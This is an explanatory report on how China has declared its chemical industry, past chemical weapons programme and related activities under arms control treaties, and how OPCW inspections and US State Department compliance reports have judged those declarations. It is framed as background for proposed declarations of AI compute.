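# China's record of declarations and inspections under the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons regimes, and what it suggests about declarations of AI compute

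## What declarations and inspections are, and who judges them

Arms control agreements often require governments to report on themselves. A declaration is a state's formal report, to a treaty body or to other states, of what it holds, makes or does, such as how many tonnes of a chemical its factories produced last year or which laboratories its army uses to study disease. An inspection is a visit by outsiders to check a declaration against the place it describes. China has made declarations for decades about its chemical industry, nuclear material, nuclear forces and biological research. Some are legally required and checked by inspectors, while others are voluntary and unchecked. This record is also relevant to a newer idea, that states should declare their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them.

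A declaration gives inspectors something definite to check, even though a government that means to cheat can also lie in it. A large industrial country has thousands of chemical plants, too many for a small inspectorate to search. With a list, inspectors can pick a plant and see whether it matches its entry. The duty to declare also makes concealment itself a breach. If a state must declare every site of some type, leaving one out breaks the rule whatever goes on inside it, and it is much easier to show that a building exists than to show what it is for. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), for example, found Burma in breach for failing to declare its past weapons programme and to destroy the factory left over from it.

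The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the ban on chemical weapons. Its staff assess each state's declarations, then visit declared sites to check their accuracy, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA). At a plant, inspectors compare the buildings and equipment with the government's description, read production records and sometimes take samples. These routine inspections imply no accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to any site, declared or not, at another member's request.

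The host keeps some control over what inspectors see. Under the Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors must work as unintrusively as possible, and the host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. It must still show that it is complying with the Convention.

### Complete, correct and on time

A declaration is complete if it includes everything the rule requires, correct if what it includes is accurate, and timely if it arrives by its deadline. A declaration can easily have one of these qualities without the others. In a hypothetical example, a factory produces a chemical that its government has to declare. Last year the main plant made 40 tonnes, and a workshop across town made another 25. The declaration is due by 31 March.

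Suppose the government declares the main plant at 40 tonnes on 20 March and leaves out the workshop. Its report is correct and timely but incomplete, and inspectors who visit the main plant may well find 40 tonnes in the books and see nothing wrong. If it lists both sites but puts the workshop at 15 tonnes, the report is complete and timely but incorrect. An ordinary visit to the workshop has a fair chance of exposing the error, because the purchase records will show raw material for 25 tonnes. If the government declares both sites correctly but files in June, the report is complete and correct but late.

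Visits to declared sites are much better at testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. To find an undeclared workshop, somebody needs a clue from elsewhere, such as a delivery note at the main plant, a shipment reported by a foreign customer's government, a satellite picture or a tip from an informer. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a legal instrument meant to address this gap, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) explains that the protocol gives inspectors broader access to information and places, so that they can offer some assurance about both declared and undeclared material.

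Timeliness is the easiest quality of a declaration to check, but the least informative to an outsider. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline of 31 March 2025 for their 2024 figures. Belgium was one day late, and Kuwait, which filed on 30 March 2026, was almost a year late. A day's delay is no sign of hidden weapons, and a government can file a false declaration on time. China met the deadline in every list in the document, but this is evidence of little more than an orderly bureaucracy.

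### The three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 members by July 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). China signed on the first day and ratified on 25 April 1997, in time to be a founding member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, so the Convention covers civilian industry too. States must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of scheduled chemicals, which the Convention sorts into three lists by the risk they pose and their civilian use.

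The nuclear regime rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which China joined in 1992. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks the use of nuclear material. The five have no such duty, but China has a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it chooses which civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. No body verifies two other kinds of nuclear report, which fall outside safeguards: yearly figures for civil plutonium, and the accounts of nuclear policy and forces that states submit to the NPT's review conferences.

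The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. China joined in 1984. The Convention has no inspectorate. In 1987 its members set up a yearly exchange of reports, called confidence-building measures, which the U.S. Department of State describes as politically binding. A state that sends no report breaks its promise to the other members but does not break the law. Of the 186 members at the end of 2024, only a little over 110 had reported that year.

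The table lists the duties relevant to China's record. Its last column shows whether each duty covers military as well as civilian activity.

| Duty | Binding or voluntary | Inspected | Public or confidential | Military activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry declarations | Binding | Yes, by the OPCW | Confidential, though other member states receive them | Yes |
| Declarations of past chemical weapons and weapons factories | Binding | Yes, by the OPCW | Confidential, though other member states receive them | Yes |
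| Declarations of abandoned chemical weapons | Binding | Yes, by the OPCW | Mostly confidential, with some totals public | Yes |
| Safeguards reports to the IAEA | Binding, for facilities that China has chosen to offer | Yes, where the IAEA selects an offered facility | Confidential | No |
| Civil plutonium figures | Voluntary | No | Public | No |
| Reports to NPT review conferences | Political commitment; each state decides the detail | No | Public | Yes, as far as the state chooses |
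| Biological confidence-building measures | Political commitment | No | Shared among members; public if the reporting state agrees | Yes |

Only the chemical weapons regime combines legally binding duties, inspectors and coverage of military sites. The public can generally read only the reports that inspectors don't check, so people outside government must rely on others' judgement of how good China's declarations are.

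### Who judges

Treaty secretariats know the most about what states declare, but they publish very little of it. The confidentiality annex allows the OPCW to require only the minimum information that it needs for its work, and states have the right to classify what they submit, as OPCW (2008) notes in its handbook on declarations. Other governments see a good deal, because the annex, in the copy that FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) keeps online, provides that members routinely receive one another's initial and annual declarations. The public sees much less. The OPCW's note of April 2026 listed which states had filed, for which class of chemical and on what day, but gave no tonnages or plant names. An outsider can tell from that note what day China filed, but not whether its declarations were correct.

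Secretariats also depend on their members for money. Stricker (2026) wrote in October, in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on American funds. A month earlier, Erath (2026) had argued in *Time To Fund the OPCW* for funding the chemical weapons inspectorate.

The fullest public verdicts on individual countries come from the US State Department. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) explains that American law requires a report to Congress by 15 April each year on how the United States and other countries are meeting their arms control obligations. The Senate required a separate report on chemical weapons as a condition of ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials draw on intelligence for both reports, which can show them undeclared activity that a visitor to declared sites would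 not see. It also means that readers often cannot see the evidence, and some findings appear only in secret annexes. Disclosure can take years. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an American official gave newly declassified details of a test that Washington says China carried out nearly six years earlier.

The State Department is also a party to the disputes it judges. In the 2025 edition of its compliance report, it found the United States in compliance with all its obligations, including those under New START, a treaty with Russia. The United States had been withholding data and refusing inspections under that treaty since 2023, which the department called lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. That may be legally correct, but a Chinese official who made the same argument would be unlikely to get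 the same benefit of the doubt.

The annual report has critics on both the left and right of American politics. During the first Trump administration, FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted it for offering little evidence. Spring and Dodge's *Annual Compliance Report* (2012), written from the right, had called an earlier edition "an exercise in ambiguity". An issue's absence from the report does not necessarily mean the State Department has no concerns about it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the 2024 and 2025 editions dropped all mention of Chinese missile transfers, while other State Department documents from those years still accused Chinese companies of supplying foreign weapons programmes.

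The department uses "violation" only for an act or omission that it has determined to be contrary to a legal obligation. When it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law are uncertain, it records a "compliance concern" and makes no determination. For political promises it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance", so a gap in a biological confidence-building report, however large, cannot by itself count as a violation.

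The chemical report adds another category, which applies to China. Under the Senate's condition, the President certifies which countries comply. A country with an open question against it can go uncertified even if no one has shown a breach. In the 2024 edition, the U.S. Department of State certified that four states (Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria) were in non-compliance. It wrote only that it "cannot certify" China's compliance, a finding it first reported in 2021.

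Iran's case shows that the two findings differ. In the 2017 report, which Iran Watch reproduces, the department could not certify Iran's compliance. In November 2018 it certified Iran as non-compliant, which would have added nothing if the two findings meant the same thing. An inability to certify means that Washington does not know enough to confirm compliance. The reason may be a real violation, limited intelligence or a refusal to answer questions, and the phrase alone does not indicate which.

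China presents its own case mainly in white papers, which are official policy statements. The State Council Information Office published the latest on this subject, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, on 27 November 2025. It is the third devoted to arms control, after those of 1995 and 2005, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*.

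Some of its claims can be checked. The government counted 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The OPCW took part in all of them, so it could easily contradict a false total. The claim that China files its chemical declarations on time matches the OPCW's own dates, at least for the latest filings. The claim that China strictly fulfils its obligations is a conclusion, and the State Council Information Office gives readers little to test it with. The paper mentions no late, missing or mistaken declarations, and it does not mention the civil plutonium figures.

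The white paper is better evidence of what Beijing thinks it is obliged to disclose. The government holds that each state should decide voluntarily how transparent to be about its nuclear weapons, in line with its own conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. That openness does not extend to warhead numbers. The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but found that it gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's nuclear build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected it to disappoint readers who wanted detail about the arsenal, and thought such detail was never likely.

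Independent researchers work from satellite images, company filings, trade statistics and scientific papers. They can publish their evidence so others can repeat or dispute the work, and neither government approves their conclusions. But they have no right to enter a site and no access to confidential declarations. They can spot a new chemical plant in Shandong on a satellite image, for example, but they cannot check whether it is on China's list, because only China, the OPCW and the other member governments can see that list.

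## Binding and inspected: China's chemical industry

Whether China must declare that Shandong plant depends on what it makes and how much. States must declare the chemicals on the Convention's three schedules and also a much larger class of plants that make other organic chemicals. The rules are strictest for weapons and loosest for these plants, which make up most of China's declared sites.

### What a state must declare

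Schedule 1 consists of weapons such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, plus a few chemicals that can be turned into them in one step. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says they have "very few peaceful uses". The Convention's Verification Annex allows each state at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. A state making more than a few kilograms a year must use one declared plant, its "single small-scale facility". China's is at the military's Institute of Chemical Defence, where OPCW staff made a technical visit in June 2019, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023).

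Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that also have some industrial use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is one chemical step away from mustard gas but also goes into inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

The remaining class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make carbon-based chemicals not on any schedule, such as solvents or drug ingredients. These plants matter because a company could, with some work, convert certain pesticide plants to make a nerve agent. The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since those elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

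The table gives the yearly thresholds, with world totals from OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on its work in 2024.

| Class | Declare a site above | Inspectors may visit above | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any amount | Any declared facility | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 229 | 42 |
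| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

A site has to count the Schedule 2 chemicals it produces, processes or consumes. For Schedule 3 chemicals and the other facilities, only production counts, so a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up does not have to appear on the list for that reason.

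States file declarations three times a year. They report the past year's activities within 90 days of its end, by 31 March (30 March in a leap year). Forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the new year begins, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due 60 days before. For the 2026 forecasts, the OPCW set deadlines of 2 October and 1 November 2025. The other facilities need no forecast. States also report their national totals for trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

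### From notice to final report

The OPCW's staff choose Schedule 2 sites for routine inspection according to risk, which they assess by looking at the chemical, the plant and what earlier visits found. They choose Schedule 3 sites and the other facilities by weighted lottery, partly to spread inspections fairly across the world.

The host government then gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches a Schedule 2 site, and at least 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 and other facilities. The inspectors arrive at an agreed point of entry, where the host may check their equipment, and travel to the site with an escort. Plant staff brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules.

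The inspectors then tour the plant. Besides checking the declaration, they look for signs that the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemical. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 at a Schedule 3 site or other facility, unless the host agrees to more. At a Schedule 2 site, the host must give them access to records as appropriate, so that they can check production figures and rule out diversion. At the others, they see records only if the host agrees that this would help. Sampling is rare everywhere. The OPCW counted six industry inspections with sampling and analysis in 2024, down from 11 in 2015.

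Before leaving, the team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing, and the two sides try to clear up anything ambiguous. The inspectors write a factual final report within 10 days. The host can add comments, and the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If uncertainties remain, he asks the host government to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, he takes it to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states.

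Few cases get near that point. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, none ended with a recorded "uncertainty" and 11 left "issues requiring further attention". In 108 of them, however, inspectors recommended that the state supply further information in its declarations. Declaration errors sent three more teams to plants that were exempt from inspection. Small mistakes are therefore normal, and a state can truthfully say that its inspections went well even if about half of them found declarations that needed correcting.

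### How China collects the figures

China adopted its Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals in 1995, two years before the Convention took effect, and amended them in 2011. It issued a list of controlled chemicals in 1996, last amended in 2020, and detailed rules in 1997, last amended in 2018, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first three of the list's four categories roughly follow the Convention's schedules, and the fourth covers the organic chemicals that the Convention leaves unscheduled.

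The system relies on permits as well as on reports from firms. Companies need official approval to build plants for controlled chemicals and to produce, import or export the chemicals. A provincial office should therefore know about many plants before their owners report any figures. A firm that wanted to keep a plant undeclared would also have to evade the licensing system or get help from the officials who run it.

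The national office that handles the daily work belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Seventeen government bodies above it meet to settle larger questions, such as changes to the law and the reception of inspectors. There are provincial offices below it, and city and county offices where the chemical industry is large. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes an online system that accepts declarations as the data come in. The office has a conflict of interest because the ministry that counts the plants also promotes industry, but this is not unusual. Britain's equivalent is part of the energy department, according to a UK government guide for firms.

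The penalties for poor reporting look light. Under the 1995 regulations as adopted, provincial authorities can fine a firm up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for concealing or refusing to hand over data on controlled chemicals. That is a small sum for a large producer, which might worry more about its permits. Serious misuse of toxic substances falls under criminal law. A 2001 amendment made it a crime to manufacture, transport or store them illegally in a way that endangers the public.

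Many errors are probably honest mistakes rather than concealment. A plant manager may not know whether a product counts as a "discrete organic chemical", the Convention's term for the compounds in the last class, or which product code to give it. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) called this a common difficulty for companies. In 2018 Chinese officials compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 such chemicals, with names, formulas and product codes, and cross-checked it with the OPCW's staff. They published it the next year, and anyone can download it for free. The catalogue is the best public evidence that China has put real work into the accuracy of its declarations, because a government that cared only about meeting the deadline would have had little reason to compile it.

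Hong Kong and Macao have their own laws on the production and trade of scheduled chemicals. Each sends its annual declaration to the OPCW through the central government.

### China's filings

In 2023 China declared 1,450 plant sites for activities in 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. By China's count, that was about 28% of all such sites in the world. The share is roughly consistent with the OPCW's world total of 5,072, though that figure is for the end of 2024.

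The Chinese government's report for 2015, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, gave 1,425 declared facilities for 2014: 38 under Schedule 2, 176 under Schedule 3 and 1,211 in the last class. The total grew by only 25 over the next eight years, although the industry was growing. This could be because a site counts once however much it expands, and because provincial governments were closing and relocating small chemical plants in the same period. Without the names of the sites, an outsider cannot tell whether China declared all the sites it should have.

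The evidence on punctuality is better. The dates below come from the OPCW and its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Where a country filed different parts on different days, the table lists both dates.

| Declaration | Deadline | China | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2023 | 30 March 2024 | 28 March | 11 and 29 March | 26 February |
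| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 12 and 21 March | 17 and 28 March | 28 March |
| Forecast for 2025, Schedule 1 | 2 October 2024 | 11 September | 1 October | 17 September |
| Forecast for 2025, Schedules 2 and 3 | 1 November 2024 | 30 October | 31 October | 30 October |
| Forecast for 2026, Schedule 1 | 2 October 2025 | 15 September | 30 September | 30 September |
| Forecast for 2026, Schedules 2 and 3 | 1 November 2025 | 31 October | 29 October | 30 October |

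All three countries met every deadline. The OPCW counts a whole declaration as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline, but China did not need this leniency. About a quarter of the states that reported on 2023 missed the deadline, and Denmark and Singapore, which nobody suspects of hiding weapons, were late two years in a row.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the larger claim that China has filed every industry declaration on time since 1997. The OPCW chart of late filers goes back that far, but it gives only the number of states, from a low of 8 for 2018 to a peak of 48 for 2003, so it can't confirm the claim. The claim is still fairly credible, because China made it in a report to the OPCW's 2023 review conference, where the other members had the means to contradict it.

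### What remains confidential

China (2025) went further at a meeting of the Executive Council in July, saying that its declarations had always been of high quality as well as on time. Outsiders can't check this because the OPCW doesn't break down its published industry figures by country. They can't tell how many of the 108 inspections with incomplete declarations took place in China, or whether any of the 11 with open issues did. Even the number of declared Chinese sites is public only because China chose to announce it, and the OPCW's report contains no American or Indian figure for comparison.

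Trade figures come closest to an independent test of whether declarations are correct, because two governments report on the same shipment. States declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and in 567 of them, about 70%, the two accounts disagreed. Eighty-nine states had at least one mismatch. The OPCW does not name them, but China is probably among them because it trades so much.

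China attributes the mismatches to differences in method. For example, customs offices classify transit countries differently, and a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can be counted in different years. This explanation is plausible, since honest governments would produce many mismatches this way. But a false entry would not stand out, because most of the other entries don't match either.

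The same paper lists the items that inspectors find states most often get wrong, including a plant's main activities, its capacity for making Schedule 2 chemicals, product codes and the number of production plants on a site. China asked the OPCW for clearer instructions on each. The list covers all members, so it is not an admission that China made these errors, though Chinese officials presumably recognised some of them from their own files.

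Serious disputes can become public despite confidentiality. The OPCW has reported publicly for years on Syria, where its staff raised 26 issues about the declaration of chemical weapons and considered only seven resolved by the end of 2024. Its account of that year's industry inspections contains no comparable dispute with China. This is mild evidence in China's favour because it suggests that no dispute over a Chinese plant became serious enough to be made public, though smaller ones may have been settled quietly.

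### How many inspectors came

By April 2023 China had received 475 industry inspections, more than any other country, according to its foreign ministry. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, noted the 500th inspection in its yearbook for 2024. China Daily's text of the 2025 white paper describes China as the first country to pass 500.

The Chinese totals don't quite match. In April 2023 the ministry counted 621 inspections, of which 475 were of industry and 146 concerned munitions that Japan left in China. The white paper counted 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, which leaves 193 others. That is 47 more than the earlier 146 in about 20 months, yet the OPCW counted only 13 inspections of Japanese munitions in China in all of 2024. The white paper's "civilian" figure probably excludes visits to the military's Schedule 1 facility, and perhaps some others,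 that the earlier industry figure included. The difference between 475 and 508 is therefore a poor guide to how often inspectors have come recently.

The years 2018 to 2022 allow a safer comparison. China reported 75 industry inspections, while the OPCW carried out 804 worldwide. China had about 28% of the sites but received about 9% of the inspections. The pandemic explains part of this gap, since travel to China was difficult for much of the period. Under a temporary arrangement in 2022, inspectors in China visited 14 Schedule 2 sites and one Schedule 1 facility, but no Schedule 3 sites or ordinary chemical plants. China says it opened five temporary points of entry and accepted teams during public holidays to help clear the backlog.

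Most of the gap would have been there without the pandemic, because the Convention limits how many inspections a large country has to accept.

### Twenty visits a year

The limit covers Schedule 3 sites and other facilities together. It is 20 inspections a year or three plus 5% of the sites a state has declared in those two classes, whichever is lower.

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most 3 + 5 = 8 inspections a year under the formula of three plus 5% of sites. The limit reaches its maximum of 20 at 340 sites, so a country can build more plants beyond that number without having to accept more inspections.

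China has 1,450 sites, far more than the number at which the limit of 20 inspections a year takes effect. The percentage rule would give 3 + 72.5 = 75.5, or 75 whole inspections. At 20 a year, inspectors would need 72.5 years to visit every site once. That slightly overstates the wait, because the total includes sites too small for inspection and a few dozen Schedule 2 sites that follow other rules. Without them, there are roughly 1,350 sites and the wait is about 67 years. Under the percentage rule alone, it would be less than 20 years.

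In 2016, inspections in China reached the limit of 20, with visits to seven Schedule 3 sites and 13 other facilities. The OPCW's 147 visits to these two classes worldwide in 2024 imply an average wait of about 33 years, so a Chinese plant can expect a visit about half as often as the average plant. China is not to blame for this, since the limit applies to every member and favors any country with a large chemical industry.

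China's limit of 20 lottery inspections a year also affects an argument over the OPCW's budget. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and planned only 210 for 2026. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the member states, urged a return to 241 in 2027. The extra inspections could not include lottery inspections in China once it had received 20 that year, but they could include more visits to its Schedule 2 sites, which the limit does not cover.

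China argues that the OPCW should reassess the risk of Schedule 2 sites that handle a group of chemicals known as 2B04, and inspect them less often. These sites make up 60 to 70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. Manufacturers increasingly use 2B04 chemicals as flame retardants, in place of older products that raised health and environmental concerns. The group also includes ingredients of sarin, because its members contain a bond between phosphorus and a small carbon group that sarin needs and that is hard to make. China's argument has some merit, since repeatedly inspecting a flame-retardant factory that keeps passing uses up visits that could go elsewhere. But the change would also mean fewer inspections in the one large part of China's industry that inspectors see fairly regularly.

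China also proposed changing the lottery so that a plant would count as uninspected again once enough time had passed since its first visit. The OPCW's staff expected the number of countries with uninspected ordinary plants to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate first visits in fewer places. China's change would return many smaller countries to the draw. It could not raise China's own maximum of 20 and might lower its actual number. But the paper also recommended repeat visits to plants with unresolved findings or large changes in production, where an inspector would probably want to go anyway.

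### What a clean record can show

China says that all its inspections have confirmed its compliance. Suppose this is right, and that inspectors make 20 random visits a year to its Schedule 3 sites and other facilities for five years without finding a serious problem. If 3% of the sites had a problem that inspectors would be sure to notice, the chance of 100 clean visits in a row would be 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, inspectors could therefore conclude that fewer than about 3% of the sites have such a problem.

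Three per cent of 1,350 is about 40 plants. Five clean years are thus good evidence against widespread false reporting, such as provincial offices routinely inventing their figures, but weak evidence about any particular plant. A given plant has only about a 14% chance of being inspected even once in ten years. If a government misused a single declared plant, inspectors would most likely never visit it, and if they did, the government would have five days' notice.

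The calculation also overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes that inspectors notice whatever is wrong. They have a day on site, seldom take samples and may not see the records. The lottery is not purely random either, because it is weighted towards some sites. But a government considering cheating can't know in advance which plant the lottery will pick, and even a small chance of exposure might deter it if the consequences were serious enough.

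The Schedule 2 record deserves more weight. According to China's report for 2015, inspectors visited seven Schedule 2 sites there that year and took samples at one. China had declared 38 such sites for 2014, so at that pace each would be inspected about every five years. Inspectors also have more time at these sites than at ordinary plants, and a stronger right to see records. If China had regularly misreported Schedule 2 chemicals, which are far more useful for making weapons than most of what ordinary plants make, inspectors would have had many chances to notice.

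These odds apply only to declared plants. Challenge inspections exist for undeclared plants, and the OPCW received no challenge inspection requests in 2024.

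## China's past chemical weapons programme and the suspicions that remain

China reports on its chemical industry every year, but it had to account for its chemical weapons only once, when it joined the Convention. That declaration is harder to check than a yearly report on working plants, because a weapons factory that closed decades ago may have been demolished and the people who ran it may be dead.

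### What a state must declare about its past

A new member has 30 days to make this declaration, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2011). The member must list any chemical weapons it owns and any factory for making them that has existed on its territory at any time since 1 January 1946. It must also list sites used mainly to develop such weapons, and the chemicals it holds for riot control.

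A state must also declare any chemical weapons or equipment for producing them that it has sent abroad or received since 1946. For equipment, the OPCW asks who was involved, what was transferred and when, and what has become of it.

Old transfers are probably the easiest to leave out of a declaration, because often only the two governments know about them. The U.S. Department of State believes that Iran sent mustard gas munitions to Libya in 1987 and never declared them. The munitions became known only after the Gaddafi government fell in 2011, when its successors found 517 artillery shells and eight bombs.

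Weapons factories that a state declares get much closer attention than ordinary chemical plants. Under Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state must close the weapons factories within 90 days, let inspectors confirm that they stay closed, and start destroying them within a year.

### What China declared

China declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it, according to *China Chemical Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In 1997 it listed small chemical agent factories, which it later destroyed under verification. Human Rights Watch's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* named China among the first eight states to declare former or existing weapons plants.

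There is some doubt about when China made its initial declarations. The State Department puts them in 1998, months after the deadline at the end of May 1997. But the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the first declaration of weapons left by Japan to May 1997. The two dates may refer to different parts of the filing, at least one of which seems to have been on time.

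China's declaration is confidential, and the public accounts don't give the number of factories, where they stood, which agents they made or how much. An Associated Press report in the NZ Herald gave only a world total of 70 declared weapons factories in 13 member states, of which 43 had been destroyed and 21 converted to peaceful use. By the end of 2014, only two states still had factories to finish destroying, according to the OPCW (2015). In 2017 the OPCW inspected former weapons factories in Iraq, Russia and Syria but none in China, which fits the account that China's are gone (OPCW, 2018).

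The NZ Herald did not list China among the states that had declared stockpiles. China seems to have told the OPCW that it once made chemical agents but had none left. Washington later asked, among other questions, what China had done with them.

Foreign suspicions predated China's declaration. In January 1991 a study for the US Congress named China among 11 probable possessors of chemical weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). In September 1993 China's foreign ministry said that China had publicly committed itself not to produce or possess such weapons. This statement was compatible with a programme that had already ended, but it did not reveal that one had existed. China told other governments considerably more once the Convention bound it.

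### Washington changes its mind

The State Department doubted China's declaration for years, then accepted most of it. The table lists the department's findings, using the Nuclear Threat Initiative's quotations for the earlier reports.

| Report | Finding on China |
|---|---|
| For 2001 | An active offensive research programme, a possible undeclared stockpile and undeclared facilities |
| 2005 | An ability to mobilise production; too little information to say whether offensive research continued |
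| 2010 | Unable to confirm that China had fully declared its past production, disposal and transfers |
| 2011 | An accurate declaration of the past programme; an open question about a drug factory |
| 2012 | No compliance issue listed |
| 2021 to 2024 | Unable to certify compliance, because of research on drug-based agents and toxins |

In 1999 the Pentagon told Congress that China was believed to hold the full range of traditional chemical agents. In March 2002 Carl Ford, a senior State Department intelligence official, testified that the Chinese military had advanced plans for chemical warfare. China's foreign ministry replied within two days that China possessed no chemical weapons and strictly observed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither government gave the public much information that could be checked.

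The 2005 finding claimed less than before, but it was harder to disprove. "Mobilisation capability" means the ability to switch to making weapons in a crisis, and any country with a large chemical industry has it to some degree. The State Department itself holds that such a capability violates the Convention only if the state maintains it for weapons purposes.

In 2011 the department concluded that China had fully declared its past production and what it did with the agents. It had been discussing the declaration with Beijing since 1998, but it did not publish the evidence that changed its mind. The conclusion is still the best public evidence in China's favour, because the department had access to intelligence as well as the declaration and was withdrawing its own charge. If the conclusion is right, the earlier suspicion of an undeclared stockpile was almost certainly wrong.

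The one large exception was a possible transfer of chemical agents to another country. The department wrote that China had not provided information on it and was "unlikely to do so". The department did not name the country or give a date. If the transfer took place after 1945 and China left it out, the declaration is incomplete, even if its account of the factories is accurate.

### A spill at a drug factory

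The open question in 2011 concerned nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent on Schedule 1. A spill at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory revealed that the plant was making the chemical as an intermediate in producing a drug. China had not declared the factory. Under a 2005 decision by the OPCW's members, such an intermediate counts towards declaration if it is stable enough to isolate, even if the plant uses it up at once.

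Denmark had the same problem with the same chemical. While preparing its declaration for 2009, the government discovered that a private company had made nitrogen mustard as an intermediate in producing a painkiller for children with cancer who are allergic to natural opiates. The company had exceeded the 10 kg limit and used too large a reactor, so on a literal reading of the Convention its plant was a chemical weapons production facility. Denmark reported this to the OPCW, halted production and brought the company's experts to answer other governments' questions. The State Department praised Denmark's openness.

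The department said only that China "may have obligations" to declare the factory, and did not accuse it of a violation. The Danish case shows how easily an honest government can miss a chemical that exists only inside a reactor. But Denmark found and reported its own mistake, while the Chinese factory became known through an accident and was still undeclared when the department wrote. The case is small, but it is a rare public example of a specific gap in China's industry declarations.

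### Exports to Iran

The United States has also accused Chinese companies of helping Iran to make chemical weapons. It imposed sanctions on Chinese firms or individuals in 1997, 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2005 for supplying chemicals or equipment. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced the 1997 sanctions, against eight firms and individuals, and said there was no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. China called those sanctions "totally groundless". In 2001 it defended Chinese firms by saying they were engaged in normal chemical trade.

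These cases are weak evidence about China's declarations, because much of the trade fell outside the declaration rules. In 1998, for example, the *Telegraph* reported that the state company SinoChem had sold Iran 500 tonnes of phosphorus pentasulphide, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Iran denied it. The chemical is on the control list of the Australia Group, a club of exporting countries that does not include China, but it is not on the Convention's schedules. China could therefore have declared every scheduled shipment correctly and still have allowed this sale, although the Convention separately forbids members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons.

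China tightened its export controls in 1998, when it added 10 unscheduled chemicals on the Australia Group's list, and again in 2002, when it set up a wider licensing system. Its commerce ministry later published cases in which private companies had tried to export sodium cyanide, potassium bifluoride and glass-lined equipment to Iran or North Korea. These cases make a blanket denial hard to defend, though they don't prove the American charges.

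### Fentanyl, venoms and toxins

The current American concern is about pharmaceutical-based agents, not the old programme. These agents are drugs such as fentanyl that act on the brain and can incapacitate or kill people who inhale them.

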